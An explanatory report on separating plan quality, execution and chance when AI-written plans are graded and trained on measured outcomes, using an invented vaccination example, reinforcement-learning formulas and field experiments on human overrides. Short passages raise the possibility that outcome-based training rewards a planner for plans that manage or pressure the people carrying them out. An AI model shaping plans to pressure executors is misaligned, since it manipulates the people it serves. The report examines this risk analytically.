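# Separating plan quality, execution quality and chance in the results of AI-written plans

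## How the result of an AI-written plan comes about

An AI system can write a plan for a clinic or a construction firm, the staff carry it out, and some months later somebody measures how it went. Developers may want to use that measurement both to grade the plan and to train the system to write better ones. In this kind of training, called reinforcement learning, each output receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm makes the system more likely to produce outputs like those with high rewards. A reward based on the measured result depends on the plan, but also on how well the staff worked and on what else happened in the meantime.

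In this report, the planner is the AI system that writes the plans, and the executor is the person, team or, in some experiments, other AI system that carries one out. The result is whatever somebody measures after execution and uses as the grade.

Suppose a health ministry wants more children vaccinated. An AI planner gets a description of a district and writes an outreach plan for the year, covering where to hold clinics, which families to visit at home and when to send reminders. The district's health team carries it out. After twelve months the ministry measures coverage, which is the share of children who have had their vaccines. The result is the rise in coverage since the start, in percentage points. The developers use that number in training, which makes plans like this one more likely if the rise was large and less likely if it was small. Then the planner writes the next round of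 plans. The case and all its figures are invented.

### Drexler's case for planning services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that very capable AI need not be a single agent pursuing goals in the world. It can instead be a set of services with bounded tasks, one of which can be to produce plans without carrying them out. In his example of design engineering, a system translates a client's wishes into specifications, generates candidate designs, scores them in simulation against objectives and constraints, and presents proposals to people. Drexler treats human oversight as part of this task, because the task is to find out what people want and provide it. He makes a similar point about strategy, where the quality of a decision matters more than its speed. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so senior decision makers lose little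 by keeping the choice for themselves.

In the 2019 report, designs that pass screening go into use, and experience with them informs later designs. Large deployments let developers learn from successes, failures and users' responses. This feedback is close to the loop in the vaccination case, though Drexler describes it in general terms. The hard part is turning that experience into a grade for one particular plan.

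In a later essay, Drexler gave the idea a more definite structure, which he calls an open agency. Generative models propose many different plans on request, most of which are discarded. Separate critics help select among the rest, task-oriented agents carry out the chosen plan in increments, with schedules and budgets, and independent monitoring guides revisions. He thinks this arrangement suits work that requires several skills over a long time, such as building a factory or developing a drug. One advantage is that the plan exists outside the system as a description that others can read, with caveats, and Drexler remarks that a badly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. This essay also uses feedback differently, to revise the plan while the work is going on rather than to train the planner on results.

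The case for planning services seems reasonable, but it depends on a separation between proposing and doing that Drexler concedes is imperfect. A system that only gives advice still affects the world through what its clients do, so the line between adviser and agent can blur. Grading plans by their results blurs it further, because the planner's grade then depends on what the clients did. Whether this rewards plans designed to manage whoever carries them out is a separate question.

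### The causal model

Write P for the plan, E for its execution, U for chance and Y for the result. Execution covers everything about how the team carried the plan out: its adherence, meaning the degree to which it did what the plan says, and also its skill, its effort and any sensible changes it made on the way. Chance covers events that affect the result and that neither the plan nor the executor caused, such as a flood or a measles scare that sends parents to the clinics. Finally, H stands for the traits that executors bring with them, such as experience and staffing. Then

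Y = f(P, E, U)

E = g(P, H)

and, substituting the second line into the first,

Y = f(P, g(P, H), U).

The plan affects the result both directly and through how the team works. Moving the clinics from the hospital to the market may reach more children even if the team works exactly as before. But if the plan runs to forty pages, the team leaders may skip half of it. If it sets a weekly target that people can meet, they may keep going through the rainy season. The plan therefore causes part of what looks like good or bad execution, and a grader who removes the effect of execution to judge the plan alone will also remove some of the plan's effect.

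Strictly, U should be an argument of g, because a flood also keeps nurses at home. Leaving it out simplifies the model and attributes such losses to chance, which seems right, since the team did not cause them.

Statisticians call E a mediator, something the plan changes and through which it affects the result. H is a moderator, which Schuler, Coffman and colleagues (2024), in *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, describe as a variable that changes the size of an effect. One of their examples is a clinician's level of training, which may affect how well the clinician delivers psychotherapy. They also warn that the same variable can be a moderator in one setting and a mediator in another, depending on when it is measured, and that statistical analysis generally cannot tell the roles apart. The analyst has to decide beforehand, from knowledge of the case. For example, a team's morale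 in January, before the plan arrives, belongs to H, but its morale in June belongs to E because the plan has had five months to affect it.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) addresses how much of a result comes by each route, using the example of a drug that gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, which may itself act on the disease or change how well the drug works. Someone who wants to know what the drug does for the population needs the total effect, which lets people take aspirin as they normally would. Someone deciding whether to encourage aspirin during treatment needs the direct effect, with aspirin held at a chosen level. A plan that changes its executor's behaviour is like the drug, and the executor's behaviour is like the aspirin.

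Pearl adds the case of a drug that works only with aspirin, given to a patient who takes aspirin only if treated. The health team's plan can work the same way. It lists the addresses of unvaccinated children, which is useful only to a team that makes home visits, and the team makes home visits only because the plan asks for them. If execution is held at what the team would have done without the plan (no visits), the list has no effect, so what Pearl calls the natural direct effect is zero. If execution is held at weekly visits, the results with and without the list may differ greatly. This difference is the controlled direct effect. The plan's contribution apart from execution therefore has no single value until someone specifies the level at which to hold execution.

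The total effect avoids this choice, and it is the basis for a definition of plan quality. The quality of a plan p is the average result it would give with a stated kind of executor, over the range of circumstances it might meet:

Q(p) = average of f(p, g(p, H), U) over H and U.

The average over H requires a choice of executors, which different definitions of a good plan make differently.

No one observes Q(p), or even the plan's effect in a single district. The natural measure of that effect is uplift, the result with the plan minus the result the same executor would have had without it. For a district that used the plan this year, the second result doesn't exist. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, explains that only one of a case's possible outcomes occurs and the rest are permanently missing, which is known as the fundamental problem of causal inference.

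Comparing districts is a substitute, but it works only if the districts are comparable. A confounder biases the comparison because it influences both which plan a district uses and the district's results. If the ministry sends its most ambitious plans to the best-staffed districts, staffing is a confounder and will make ambitious plans look better than they are. Schuler and colleagues distinguish confounders from mediators by their order. A confounder comes before the thing under study and helps to cause it, while a mediator comes after and results from it.

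Confounding can hide whether an action helped or harmed, as well as exaggerate its effect. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment in language models, constructs such a case, adapted here to vaccination. An official gives a plan built on home visits to the half of the districts where families live scattered, and a plan built on clinics to the crowded half. Every district meets its target, but the records omit that the plans were assigned this way. Perhaps home visits would have succeeded everywhere and clinics would have failed in the scattered districts, in which case home visits raise the average success rate by 50 percentage points compared with clinics. Or perhaps clinics would have succeeded everywhere and home visits would have failed in the crowded districts, in which case home visits lower it by 50 points. The records would be identical in both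 cases, so collecting more of the same data can't show which is true.

Random assignment of plans to districts removes this problem on average, because staffing and settlement patterns then have no influence on who gets which plan. Bulbulia notes that it measures the effect of giving a team the plan, whether or not the team follows it, and that estimating the effect under full adherence takes further assumptions. Random assignment also doesn't establish what the executors contributed. *Mechanisms of implementing public health interventions*, a pooled analysis of randomised trials, examined whether interventions raised the uptake of health policies by changing things such as knowledge, skills and resources. It assumed that random allocation kept the effects of the intervention on these mediators and on uptake free of confounding, but did not assume this for the effect of the mediators on uptake.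 A good manager, for example, may produce both a skilled staff and a high uptake, even if the skills contribute little to the uptake.

### From the result to the training signal

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much of a result each decision caused. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trace it to Marvin Minsky, who asked in 1961 how to distribute the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it. They observe that late and noisy feedback makes it hard to tell a lucky outcome from one that good decisions produced. Their survey covers a single agent acting over time and sets aside which of several agents deserves the credit. When a planner works with executors, credit has to be divided both among decisions over time and among agents.

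The problem is already severe when no people are involved. According to Zhang, a language model's written solution to a mathematics problem can run from 500 to more than 30,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), with one reward at the end, and a task in which the model uses tools may run to a hundred turns or more. A vaccination plan produces one number at the end of a year, and that number is the only measure of every choice in the plan and everything the team decided after reading it.

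The basic training method, REINFORCE, does not try to sort this out. Let x be the description of the district, θ the planner's adjustable parameters, and π(P | x) the probability that the planner writes plan P for that district. After the result Y comes in, the update is

θ ← θ + α · Y · ∇ log π(P | x).

The last factor is the direction to move the parameters to make P more likely, and α sets the size of the step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares this to ordinary training by example, where the examples are the system's own past outputs and each is weighted by how well it turned out. The method needs no model of how actions lead to rewards, which is useful when a district health team carries out the plan, since nobody has a formula for f or g. But the update also does not distinguish between causes. A two-point gain in coverage pushes the planner equally hard towards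 the plan that preceded it, whether the gain came from better clinic sites, nurses who gave up their weekends or a mild rainy season.

If coverage rises at least a little everywhere, Y is always positive, and the update pushes up the probability of every plan the planner tries. Developers therefore subtract a baseline b, an expected result, from Y, so that the update pushes down the probability of a plan with a disappointing result. Subtracting b does not change the average update as long as the baseline does not depend on the action taken, a condition that *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states explicitly. The average stays the same because the probabilities of all possible plans add up to one whatever θ is, so the average of ∇ log π over the planner's own plans is zero, and multiplying it by b still gives zero. A well-chosen baseline reduces only the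 scatter of the updates.

The condition matters more with human executors than in mathematics. An expected rise meets the condition if it is calculated from the district's past coverage and the team's staffing before the plan arrived, but not if it is calculated from the team's effort during the year, because effort is part of E and the plan helped to determine E. Correcting for the executor's effort therefore brings back the bias that the condition is meant to keep out, even though the correction seems fair to the planner.

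Developers of language models often get the baseline from a group. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model to solve mathematics problems, introduced the method under the name Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Earlier practice was to train a second model, about as large as the first, to predict the reward. GRPO instead samples several answers to one question and uses their average reward as the baseline. It then divides each difference by the group's standard deviation:

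advantage of answer i = (Yᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose four plans for one kind of district produce rises of 3, 9, 14 and 6 points. The mean is 8 and the standard deviation about 4.1, so the advantages are roughly −1.2, +0.2, +1.5 and −0.5. Training makes the second and third plans more likely and the other two less likely. In the version that scores only final outcomes, every token of an answer gets the same advantage, so training reinforces a bad paragraph in the third plan as much as a good one.

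*DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers to each question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the method suits language models because it is easy to generate many answers to one prompt, whereas a robot cannot easily try many actions from the same state. Plans carried out by people have the same limitation as the robot's actions. A planner can write 64 plans for a district in an afternoon, but the district can carry out only one of them in a given year. The group therefore has to come from different districts, each with its own team and weather. Subtracting the group's average from each district's result removes the effects of what the districts share, such as a national vaccine shortage, but leaves the effects of everything that differs between them.

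### The figures for the vaccination example

How much sets them apart is an empirical matter, and the vaccination case needs numbers. Let true plan quality vary from plan to plan with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, team performance with a standard deviation of 5, and the effect of outside events with a standard deviation of 8. These are invented figures and describe no real programme. In the simplest version the three vary independently and add up:

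Y = m + q + h + u,

where m is the average rise, q the plan's departure from average quality, h the team's departure and u that of outside events. Since plan quality is an average over results that executors produced, q already includes whatever the plan typically does to the way teams work. What is left for h is the difference between a strong team and a weak one that would show under any plan.

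If a plan one standard deviation better than average goes to a team one standard deviation below average, in a year one standard deviation worse than usual, the result is 2 − 5 − 8, or 11 points below the average rise. Training the AI on that result alone makes it less likely to write such plans. A plan one standard deviation worse than average, with a team and a year each one standard deviation better than average, comes out 11 points above the average rise.

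## Which executor a plan is judged against

Plan quality is undefined until someone specifies which executors to average over, and the choice can change which of two plans is better. Suppose plan X tells a district team to send vaccines to village posts and to send nurses there too. It scores 100 if the team does both. If the team does only one, the vaccines and nurses end up in different places and the score is 0. If it does neither, everything stays at the hospital and the score is 40. Plan Y has a single step, sending reminders to parents, and scores 60 if the team does it and 40 if not. Plan X is therefore better for a team that completes every step, but worse for a team that would complete only one of X's steps.

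Let θ now stand for adherence rather than for the planner's parameters, and specifically for the probability that a team does any given step, independently of the other steps. The average scores are

X: 100θ² + 40(1 − θ)²

Y: 60θ + 40(1 − θ).

A team with θ = 0.9 averages 81.4 with plan X and 58 with plan Y, so X is much better for that team. A team with θ = 0.6 averages 42.4 with X and 52 with Y, so Y is better. The plans tie at θ = 5/7 (about 0.71). Below θ = 4/7 (about 0.57), X does worse than having no plan, because the team stops halfway too often.

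An adherence rate alone isn't enough to determine which plan is better either. Suppose that each team does either everything a plan asks or none of it, with the same probabilities as before. Plan X then averages 94 at θ = 0.9 and 76 at θ = 0.6, and it beats Y at every level of adherence above zero. X does badly when it is half finished, and these teams never leave a plan half finished. A description of an executor therefore needs to include whether its omissions tend to occur together, as well as how many there are.

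### Three standards

Three choices of executor seem reasonable: one who carries out the plan perfectly, a reference population of executors, and the actual team that will get the plan. If half the teams in the population have θ = 0.9 and half have θ = 0.6, and teams skip steps independently, the two plans score as follows under each choice.

| Executor | Plan X | Plan Y |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect execution | 100 | 60 |
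| Reference population | 61.9 | 55 |
| Actual team, θ = 0.9 | 81.4 | 58 |
| Actual team, θ = 0.6 | 42.4 | 52 |

Perfect execution means that the team does exactly what the plan asks. In the causal model, judging a plan by this standard holds execution E at a fixed level, as Pearl's controlled direct effect does, and averages over chance alone. The standard is good for checking whether a plan makes sense, since a plan that fails even when a team follows it exactly is flawed. It also suits plans that a machine will carry out. A simulation that scores designs, like the one in Drexler's account of design engineering, applies this standard unless somebody builds human lapses into it.

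Scoring plans as if they will be executed perfectly gives a flawed training signal when people carry them out, because a planner loses nothing by adding a step that most teams will skip, even if skipping it ruins the rest of the plan. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, note that work on algorithms that assist people often concentrates on predicting outcomes and does not explicitly model how the algorithm changes the person's decision. They find this worrying because such assistants have repeatedly failed to improve human decisions.

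A reference population is a stated mix of executors, such as all the district teams in the country. It is the natural standard for comparing two planners, or two versions of one planner, because both face the same mix. It also suits a ministry that has to issue one plan to everybody. A plan's score has to be the average of the executors' results rather than the result calculated for one average executor. A single team with the population's mean adherence of 0.75 would score 58.75 with plan X, while the population's average score is 61.9. With other mixes, the error can be large enough to lead to the wrong choice of plan. A ranking for one population may not hold for another, so a planner trained on well-staffed districts may learn to write plans like X and keep writing them for districts that can't finish them.

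The actual executor is the right standard when choosing a plan for a particular team. If the ministry gives X to the teams with θ = 0.9 and Y to the others, the average rises from 61.9 to 66.7. A planner can learn to make this distinction only if it receives a description of the team beforehand and its grades reflect how that kind of team performed.

Grades from different teams are hard to compare, though. A team with θ = 0.6 that gets plan Y averages 52, which is the best available for that team. A team with θ = 0.9 that gets the same plan averages 58, although X would have given it 81.4. Comparing uplift doesn't help, because both teams would have scored 40 without a plan, so the worse choice still shows the larger uplift. The developers need to compare plans within one kind of team, so they have to estimate how each team works, which raises its own statistical problems. The standard also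 credits the planner with any effect its plan has on the team's adherence, including effects that come from putting pressure on the people who carry it out.

### Advice that people follow part of the time

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, worked out the theory of partial adherence for advice that consists of many decisions in sequence. They use a Markov decision process, in which a person faces a state (a patient's condition, for example), chooses an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the action. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for every state. The person has a usual practice, π_base, and receives a recommended policy, π_alg. The policy that takes effect is a mixture of the two:

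π_eff = θ · π_alg + (1 − θ) · π_base.

θ is usually the probability that the person follows the advice at each decision, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). When they don't follow it, they do what they would have done anyway. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the best advice stays the same if the person instead chooses when to deviate to do the most damage, as long as adherence never falls below θ. They leave open the case in which lapses are random but persist over time, as with the teams that do everything or nothing.

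Their main example shows why the best decision can be bad advice. In a medical reading of it, a doctor usually gives a familiar treatment, after which the patient does well and each later period is worth 1. The algorithm recommends a new treatment that brings an extra 0.1 at once and leads to the same good outcome, provided that the doctor also follows the advice on what to do next. The doctor's usual follow-up is wrong for the new treatment, and if the doctor falls back on it each later period is worth −1. Let λ be the discount factor, so that a reward one period later counts λ times as much. Partial adherence then changes the total value, compared with usual practice, by

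0.1θλ − 2θ(1 − θ) · λ²/(1 − λ).

The first term is the small benefit of the new treatment. In the second, θ(1 − θ) is the probability that the doctor starts the new treatment and then reverts to habit, and 2 is the loss per period when that happens. With λ = 0.5, usual practice is worth 0.50 and the advice is worth 0.55 if the doctor follows it fully. At 90% adherence the total is 0.455, which is worse than giving no advice. The advice is harmful when adherence is above zero but below 95%, and the best recommendation in that range is usual practice.

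Grand-Clément and Pauphilet derive a general result from this example. For any level of adherence below 100%, even 99%, and any size of loss, there is a decision problem in which advice that is optimal for someone who always follows it does worse than usual practice by at least that loss. The loss grows as later periods count for more. At 99% adherence, it is about 1.8 when λ = 0.99 and about 20 when λ = 0.999, while following the advice perfectly never gains more than 0.1.

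This is a worst-case result. Usual practice is worth 98 when λ = 0.99 and 998 when λ = 0.999, so the loss is about 2% of the total in both cases. The share would be larger if the bad outcome were worse, but the theorem doesn't imply that ordinary problems look like this, and the paper's numerical examples are milder. One example is about when to repair a machine that the operators, by habit, never repair. The standard optimal advice remains best down to about 88% adherence. Below that, ignoring adherence loses up to 13.34% of what the best advice would achieve. If the operators already repair the machine once it has broken down, the loss is at most 4.01%. The planner therefore needs to know what people do when they ignore the advice, as well as how often they ignore it.

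If the adherence rate θ and the usual practice are known, one can account for partial adherence by replacing the consequences of each recommendation with a mixture of what happens when the person follows it and what happens when they don't, then solving an ordinary Markov decision process. The resulting advice never does worse than usual practice, and its value never falls as adherence rises. When adherence is close enough to complete, the advice is the same as the best decision.

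Developers seldom know θ in advance, but they can sometimes learn it. In *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations*, Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos (2023) track how often the person takes the recommended action, and use that share while learning which recommendations work. They assume that the person's usual practice is known and always gives the same action in the same state, since otherwise an observer couldn't tell adherence from habit. Even then, the observer can't tell them apart when the recommendation matches the habit. These requirements are much harder to meet for a vaccination plan than for an inventory system, because a district team makes hundreds of small choices a year and many go unrecorded.

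The simplest version of the model also keeps θ fixed whatever the advice is. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet discuss extensions in which adherence depends on the state or the recommended action, and a field experiment they cite shows why that matters. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, studied Alibaba Group warehouses where an algorithm tells workers which box to use for an order. Workers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages. The researchers wrote a new algorithm that predicts which packages a worker is likely to move to a larger box and changes those instructions beforehand, then randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the old one. The experiment covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages over two weeks in 2018, according to the Kellogg School's summary.

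For the packages the new algorithm targeted, the rate of switching to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, which Grand-Clément and Pauphilet report as a relative reduction of 19.3%. Average packing time for these packages fell by 4.5%. The old algorithm focused on filling boxes tightly. Its instructions may well have been better for a worker who always followed them, but the altered instructions gave better results with the workers Alibaba had. The gain in packing time applies only to the targeted packages, a minority chosen because trouble was likely.

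### Failed theories and failed implementations

Programme evaluators have dealt with a version of this problem since at least the 1960s. Edward Suchman, in *Evaluative Research* (1967), and Carol Weiss, in *Evaluation Research* (1972), distinguished two ways in which a social programme can fail. It may never start the process its designers intended, which is a failure of implementation, or it may start the process without producing the hoped-for effect, which is a failure of the theory behind the programme. If a health team makes the home visits in its plan and coverage stays flat, that casts doubt on the idea that visits persuade parents, but flat coverage is very weak evidence about that idea if the team made hardly any visits.

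Training a planner by penalising it for failures of theory but not for failures of implementation amounts to judging its plans by perfect execution. Plan X has a sound theory, since it scores 100 whenever a team completes it, but a team at θ = 0.6 usually fails to complete it and would do better with Y. An evaluator who wants to know whether vaccines and nurses should go to the villages can rightly ignore that failure, but a ministry deciding which plan to send this team next year should count it, because the planner chose how long and difficult the plan would be.

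Joseph Durlak and Emily DuPre reviewed evidence from more than 500 studies of prevention and health promotion programmes in *Implementation Matters* (2008). They concluded that average effects were at least two to three times as large when staff implemented a programme carefully and without serious problems. Good results often came with implementation of around 60%, few studies got above 80%, and none recorded 100% for everyone who delivered the programme. If plans for district teams are at all similar, almost no team will execute one perfectly.

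The two-to-three-fold figure is harder to interpret because most such comparisons are between sites that implemented a programme well and sites that didn't, without random assignment. Good management may therefore be a confounder here too. The review provides strong evidence that a measured effect depends on who delivers the programme, but weaker evidence of how much better a given site would do if its adherence improved.

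### When departing from the plan helps

A departure from the plan often isn't a fault, though all of this treats it as one. The people who carry out a plan know things that its author does not. The Alibaba researchers found that some packers departed from the algorithm's instructions because they were unwilling or unable to follow them precisely, but others did so because they had better information. For instance, the algorithm did not account for whether items could fold or compress, so a worker could sometimes fit an order into a smaller box than it recommended.

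In a second version of Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's example, the doctor's usual follow-up suits the new treatment better than the recommended one does. Usual practice is worth 0.50 and full adherence 0.55 as before, but a doctor who follows the advice about half the time averages 0.78. The gain comes from cases where the doctor starts the new treatment as advised and then follows up in the usual way. They point out that in their model this can happen only when neither the advice nor the usual practice is optimal, which is presumably normal for a plan written at a distance.

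The best field evidence comes from an experiment at a US car-parts retailer, reported in Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020). A data-driven tool flagged poorly selling products for removal from particular stores, but merchants could overrule it and often kept the products. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet put the override rate at 71.24%, while George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), an account of the experiment from one of the researchers' universities, gives it as more than half. For twelve months, the company honoured the merchants' overrides for more than 30,000 products in some stores and ignored them in other, randomly chosen stores.

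The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. But they raised it for products new to the market, by more than 23% according to George Mason University. New products have little sales history for a tool to learn from, while merchants can ask suppliers how a part is selling elsewhere, and the researchers heard in interviews that they do this all the time. Profitability fell overall because most of the products were past their growth stage, and the tool did better on those.

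This design measures the same advice under two of the standards. The stores that ignored overrides show what the advice achieves with perfect execution, and the stores that honoured them show what it achieves with the company's actual merchants. Because the stores were chosen at random, the difference between the two groups' results estimates how much the merchants' overrides helped or hurt. A count of overrides would have been misleading because it treats profitable and costly ones alike. For new products, a grader who corrected every result for low adherence would make the same mistake and excuse the tool for advice that the merchants were right to reject.

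The stage at which people apply their knowledge may also matter. In a later experiment at a chain selling spare parts, described in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025), merchants could change the sales forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm. Profitability rose by 4.92% on average compared with automation alone. The two experiments differ in more than when people intervened, so they don't establish that correcting a forecast is always better than overruling a decision. But they are evidence against any general rule that human changes make algorithmic advice worse. A planner could mark the parts of a plan that depend on local facts and leave those for the team to fill in.

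Another response to deviation is to restrict it. HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico*, relaying a 2026 Business Insider report, describes software that Amazon was testing for allocating warehouse staff. The company planned to limit managers' freedom to overrule the software's recommendations, and an internal document argued that nobody can meaningfully measure an algorithm's accuracy without such control. Managers complained that the software moved people away after brief dips in volume and didn't know which workers suited which jobs. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* adds that managers distrusted the software most when its advice seemed to threaten their own area's output, so some of the resistance may have come from conflicting goals rather than better information. Amazon replied that the software was on trial at a small number of American sites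 and that managers still made the final staffing decisions.

The document's argument has some merit, because results are hard to interpret when they mix good advice with unrecorded departures from it. But enforcement measures only what the advice achieves when people follow it exactly. To learn whether the managers' objections are sound, Amazon would have to enforce the advice at randomly chosen sites and let managers overrule it at the rest, as the parts retailer did.

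## What chance does to the training signal

Suppose the ministry has decided which teams a plan should suit and assigns plans to districts by lottery, so good plans don't tend to go to good teams. Each result still depends partly on how strong the team was and how hard the year was. In the vaccination model, Y = m + q + h + u, the developers want to learn q. Under a lottery, both h and u are noise to them, although a team's strength isn't luck in the ordinary sense.

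### The average update and the single update

Write ε for the noise, h + u, and assume that it averages zero for every plan. REINFORCE moves the planner's parameters in proportion to (Y − b) · ∇ log π(P | x), so the part of the update that comes from noise is ε · ∇ log π(P | x). For any given plan the second factor is constant and the first averages zero. Hence

average of ε · ∇ log π(P | x) = 0,

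and the update points, on average, in the same direction as if the developers could see plan quality itself. The noise can be large, and it can be larger for some plans than for others, as long as it averages zero for each of them.

A single update is much less reliable. Independent variances add, so the variance of the results is 2² + 5² + 8² = 4 + 25 + 64 = 93. Plan quality accounts for 4 of those 93 units, or 4.3%. If all three parts follow normal distributions, the best estimate of a plan's quality from one result is

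estimated q = (4/93) · (Y − m).

A result 10 points above average therefore implies a plan only about 0.4 points better than average. The result reduces the standard deviation of the developers' uncertainty about q from 2 points to 1.96. If one of two plans is 2 points better and the ministry tries each once, the better plan gets the better result 56% of the time.

To tell two such plans apart, the ministry has to execute each of them n times, where

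n = 2σ² (z₁ + z₂)² / d².

Here σ² is the variance of the results of one plan, 25 + 64 = 89, and d is the true difference, 2 points. For a two-sided test at the 5% level z₁ is 1.96, and for 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference) z₂ is 0.84. With these values n is about 349 executions of each plan. If the developers could remove the effect of outside events completely, σ² would fall to 25 and n to about 98. A country with 100 districts would need seven years for the first comparison and two for the second. Detecting a true difference of 1 point would take four times as many executions in each case.

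Training pools evidence across plans, so it doesn't have to settle every comparison of this kind. Suppose half of all plans put clinics in markets, and this adds 2 points. About 720 executions, all of different plans, are then enough to detect the effect, and the same executions provide evidence about every other feature that varies independently. The planner can therefore learn which features tend to help long before anyone can tell whether a particular plan was good, although 720 district-years is still a lot of data for detecting one 2-point effect.

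### When noise pushes learning in one direction

The cancellation depends on the algorithm using results in proportion to their size, and several common methods don't. GRPO, for example, divides each plan's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose three plans in a group of four always produce a rise of 3 points, while the fourth produces 40 points one time in ten and nothing otherwise. The fourth plan is the best, with an average of 4 points. Its advantage is +1.73 when it succeeds, the maximum possible in a group of four, and −1.73 when it fails. Its average advantage is therefore about −1.4, so training makes the best plan less likely. If the developers subtract the group average but skip the division, the plan's average advantage is +0.75 and training makes it more likely. Other noise in the group would soften the effect of the division.

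A different recipe has the opposite fault. Some developers keep only the outputs with the best results and train the system to imitate them. Suppose that they keep results above 2, on a scale where the average is 0. A steady plan, such as weekly clinics all year, has results with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A gamble, such as staking the year's budget on one mass-vaccination weekend, has mean −0.5 and standard deviation 3. Assuming normal distributions, the probability that a plan passes is

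1 − Φ((2 − mean) / standard deviation),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The gamble passes 20% of the time and the steady plan 2.3%. If the planner starts by writing both equally often, about 90% of the examples it learns from are gambles. If it copies that mix and the developers filter again, the share rises to nearly 99%, although the gamble is the worse plan.

When chance affects all plans alike, the filter mostly selects lucky districts, though it doesn't favour risky plans. In the vaccination example, the top tenth of results average 16.9 points above the mean, but the plans that produced them are only 0.7 points better than average.

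Selection also distorts what people believe about the plan they choose. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, explain it for two treatments in an experiment, with true means μ₁ and μ₂ and estimates μ̂₁ and μ̂₂:

average of max(μ̂₁, μ̂₂) ≥ max(μ₁, μ₂).

The plan with the best result was probably lucky as well as good. If ten districts each try a different plan, the best result will on average be 14.8 points above the mean, but the plan that produced it will be only 0.6 points better than average. A ministry that rolls out this plan expecting the same result will fall about 14 points short, and it may well blame the teams.

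Berman and colleagues distinguish this overstatement from regret, the loss from not choosing the truly best option. The best of the ten plans beats the average plan by 3.1 points on average, so regret here is about 2.4 points. Adjusting the winner's estimate corrects the overstatement but doesn't change regret, which depends only on which plan the ministry picks.

Random rewards can even seem to improve a model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) discusses reports that Qwen-Math language models did much better on a mathematics benchmark after training on rewards unrelated to whether their answers were right. One explanation is that the models had already seen many of the problems and that training reinforced memorised solutions. Another is clipping, a limit that common algorithms place on how far one update can change a probability. The findings conflict, and the cause is unsettled. But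 they suggest that the cancellation in the formula may not hold in a practical algorithm, and that a planner might improve or change for reasons unrelated to how its plans turned out.

### Graders who know the result

Developers might try to avoid the noise by asking experts to judge the plan itself, but this works less well if the experts know the outcome. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave students descriptions of medical decisions and monetary gambles, together with the outcomes. The students had all the relevant information the decision maker had, yet they rated the same decision as better reasoned when the outcome was good. Those who were asked said that outcomes should not affect such ratings. Aiyer, Feldman and colleagues repeated the first of the five experiments in 2023 with a much larger online sample and again found that outcomes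 changed people's ratings.

An expert can reasonably adjust a plan's grade after seeing its result. In the vaccination example, the right adjustment is 0.4 points of quality for every 10 points of result, and a larger one puts noise back into the grade. If the developers then combine that grade with the measured result, they count the same luck twice. The simplest remedy is to collect the grades before the results exist. If the plans have already been carried out, experts can grade them without seeing the results.

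### Shrinkage and repeated execution

The factor 4/93 is an example of shrinkage, which pulls an estimate towards the average in proportion to how noisy it is. After n executions of the same plan with independent noise, the estimate becomes

estimated q = [4 / (4 + 89/n)] · (mean result − m).

| Executions of the plan | Factor, raw results | Factor, outside events removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
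| 10 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 22 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

Shrinkage can change which plan looks best if some plans have more data than others. A plan with one result 10 points above average has an estimated quality of +0.4. A plan that averages 3 points above average over 20 executions has an estimated quality of +1.4, so it is the better choice. When every plan has the same number of results, shrinkage scales all the estimates by the same factor and doesn't change the ranking. In training, shrinking every advantage by the same factor is equivalent to taking smaller steps.

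To use the formula, the developers also need to know how much plans differ in quality. If they believed that the variance of q was 16 rather than 4, they would read a 10-point surplus as 1.5 points of quality instead of 0.4. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, address this problem in online experiments at Meta. They note that Bayesian methods, which start from a prior belief of this kind, may be especially sensitive to it after selection, and they add shrinkage factors specific to each experiment to make the estimates more robust. Meta can base its prior on many past experiments, but a ministry in its first year of using AI-written plans has no past results to draw on.

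No single correction is best for every purpose. In simulations, Berman and colleagues found that the uncorrected estimate had the least bias when the treatments differed greatly. When the treatments were similar, it was better to use cross-fitting, which chooses the winner on one part of the data and estimates its value on another. Corrections also tend to make estimates more variable, so an organisation with a well-tested default may be unable to say with confidence that the winner beats it, even if it does.

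Repeated execution is the most dependable remedy and needs no prior, but it isn't necessarily the best use of a fixed number of districts in training. If the planner writes a new plan for every district, the average update is as noisy as it would be if the districts shared a few plans, but it draws on a larger sample of what the planner can write. Repeating a plan is useful when somebody has to approve that particular plan. Repetition within one year also can't average out what all districts have in common. If national events account for a quarter of the variance from outside events, averaging a plan's results over 100 districts removes none of that quarter. Comparing two plans in the same year cancels the effect of national events, provided that they affect both plans equally.

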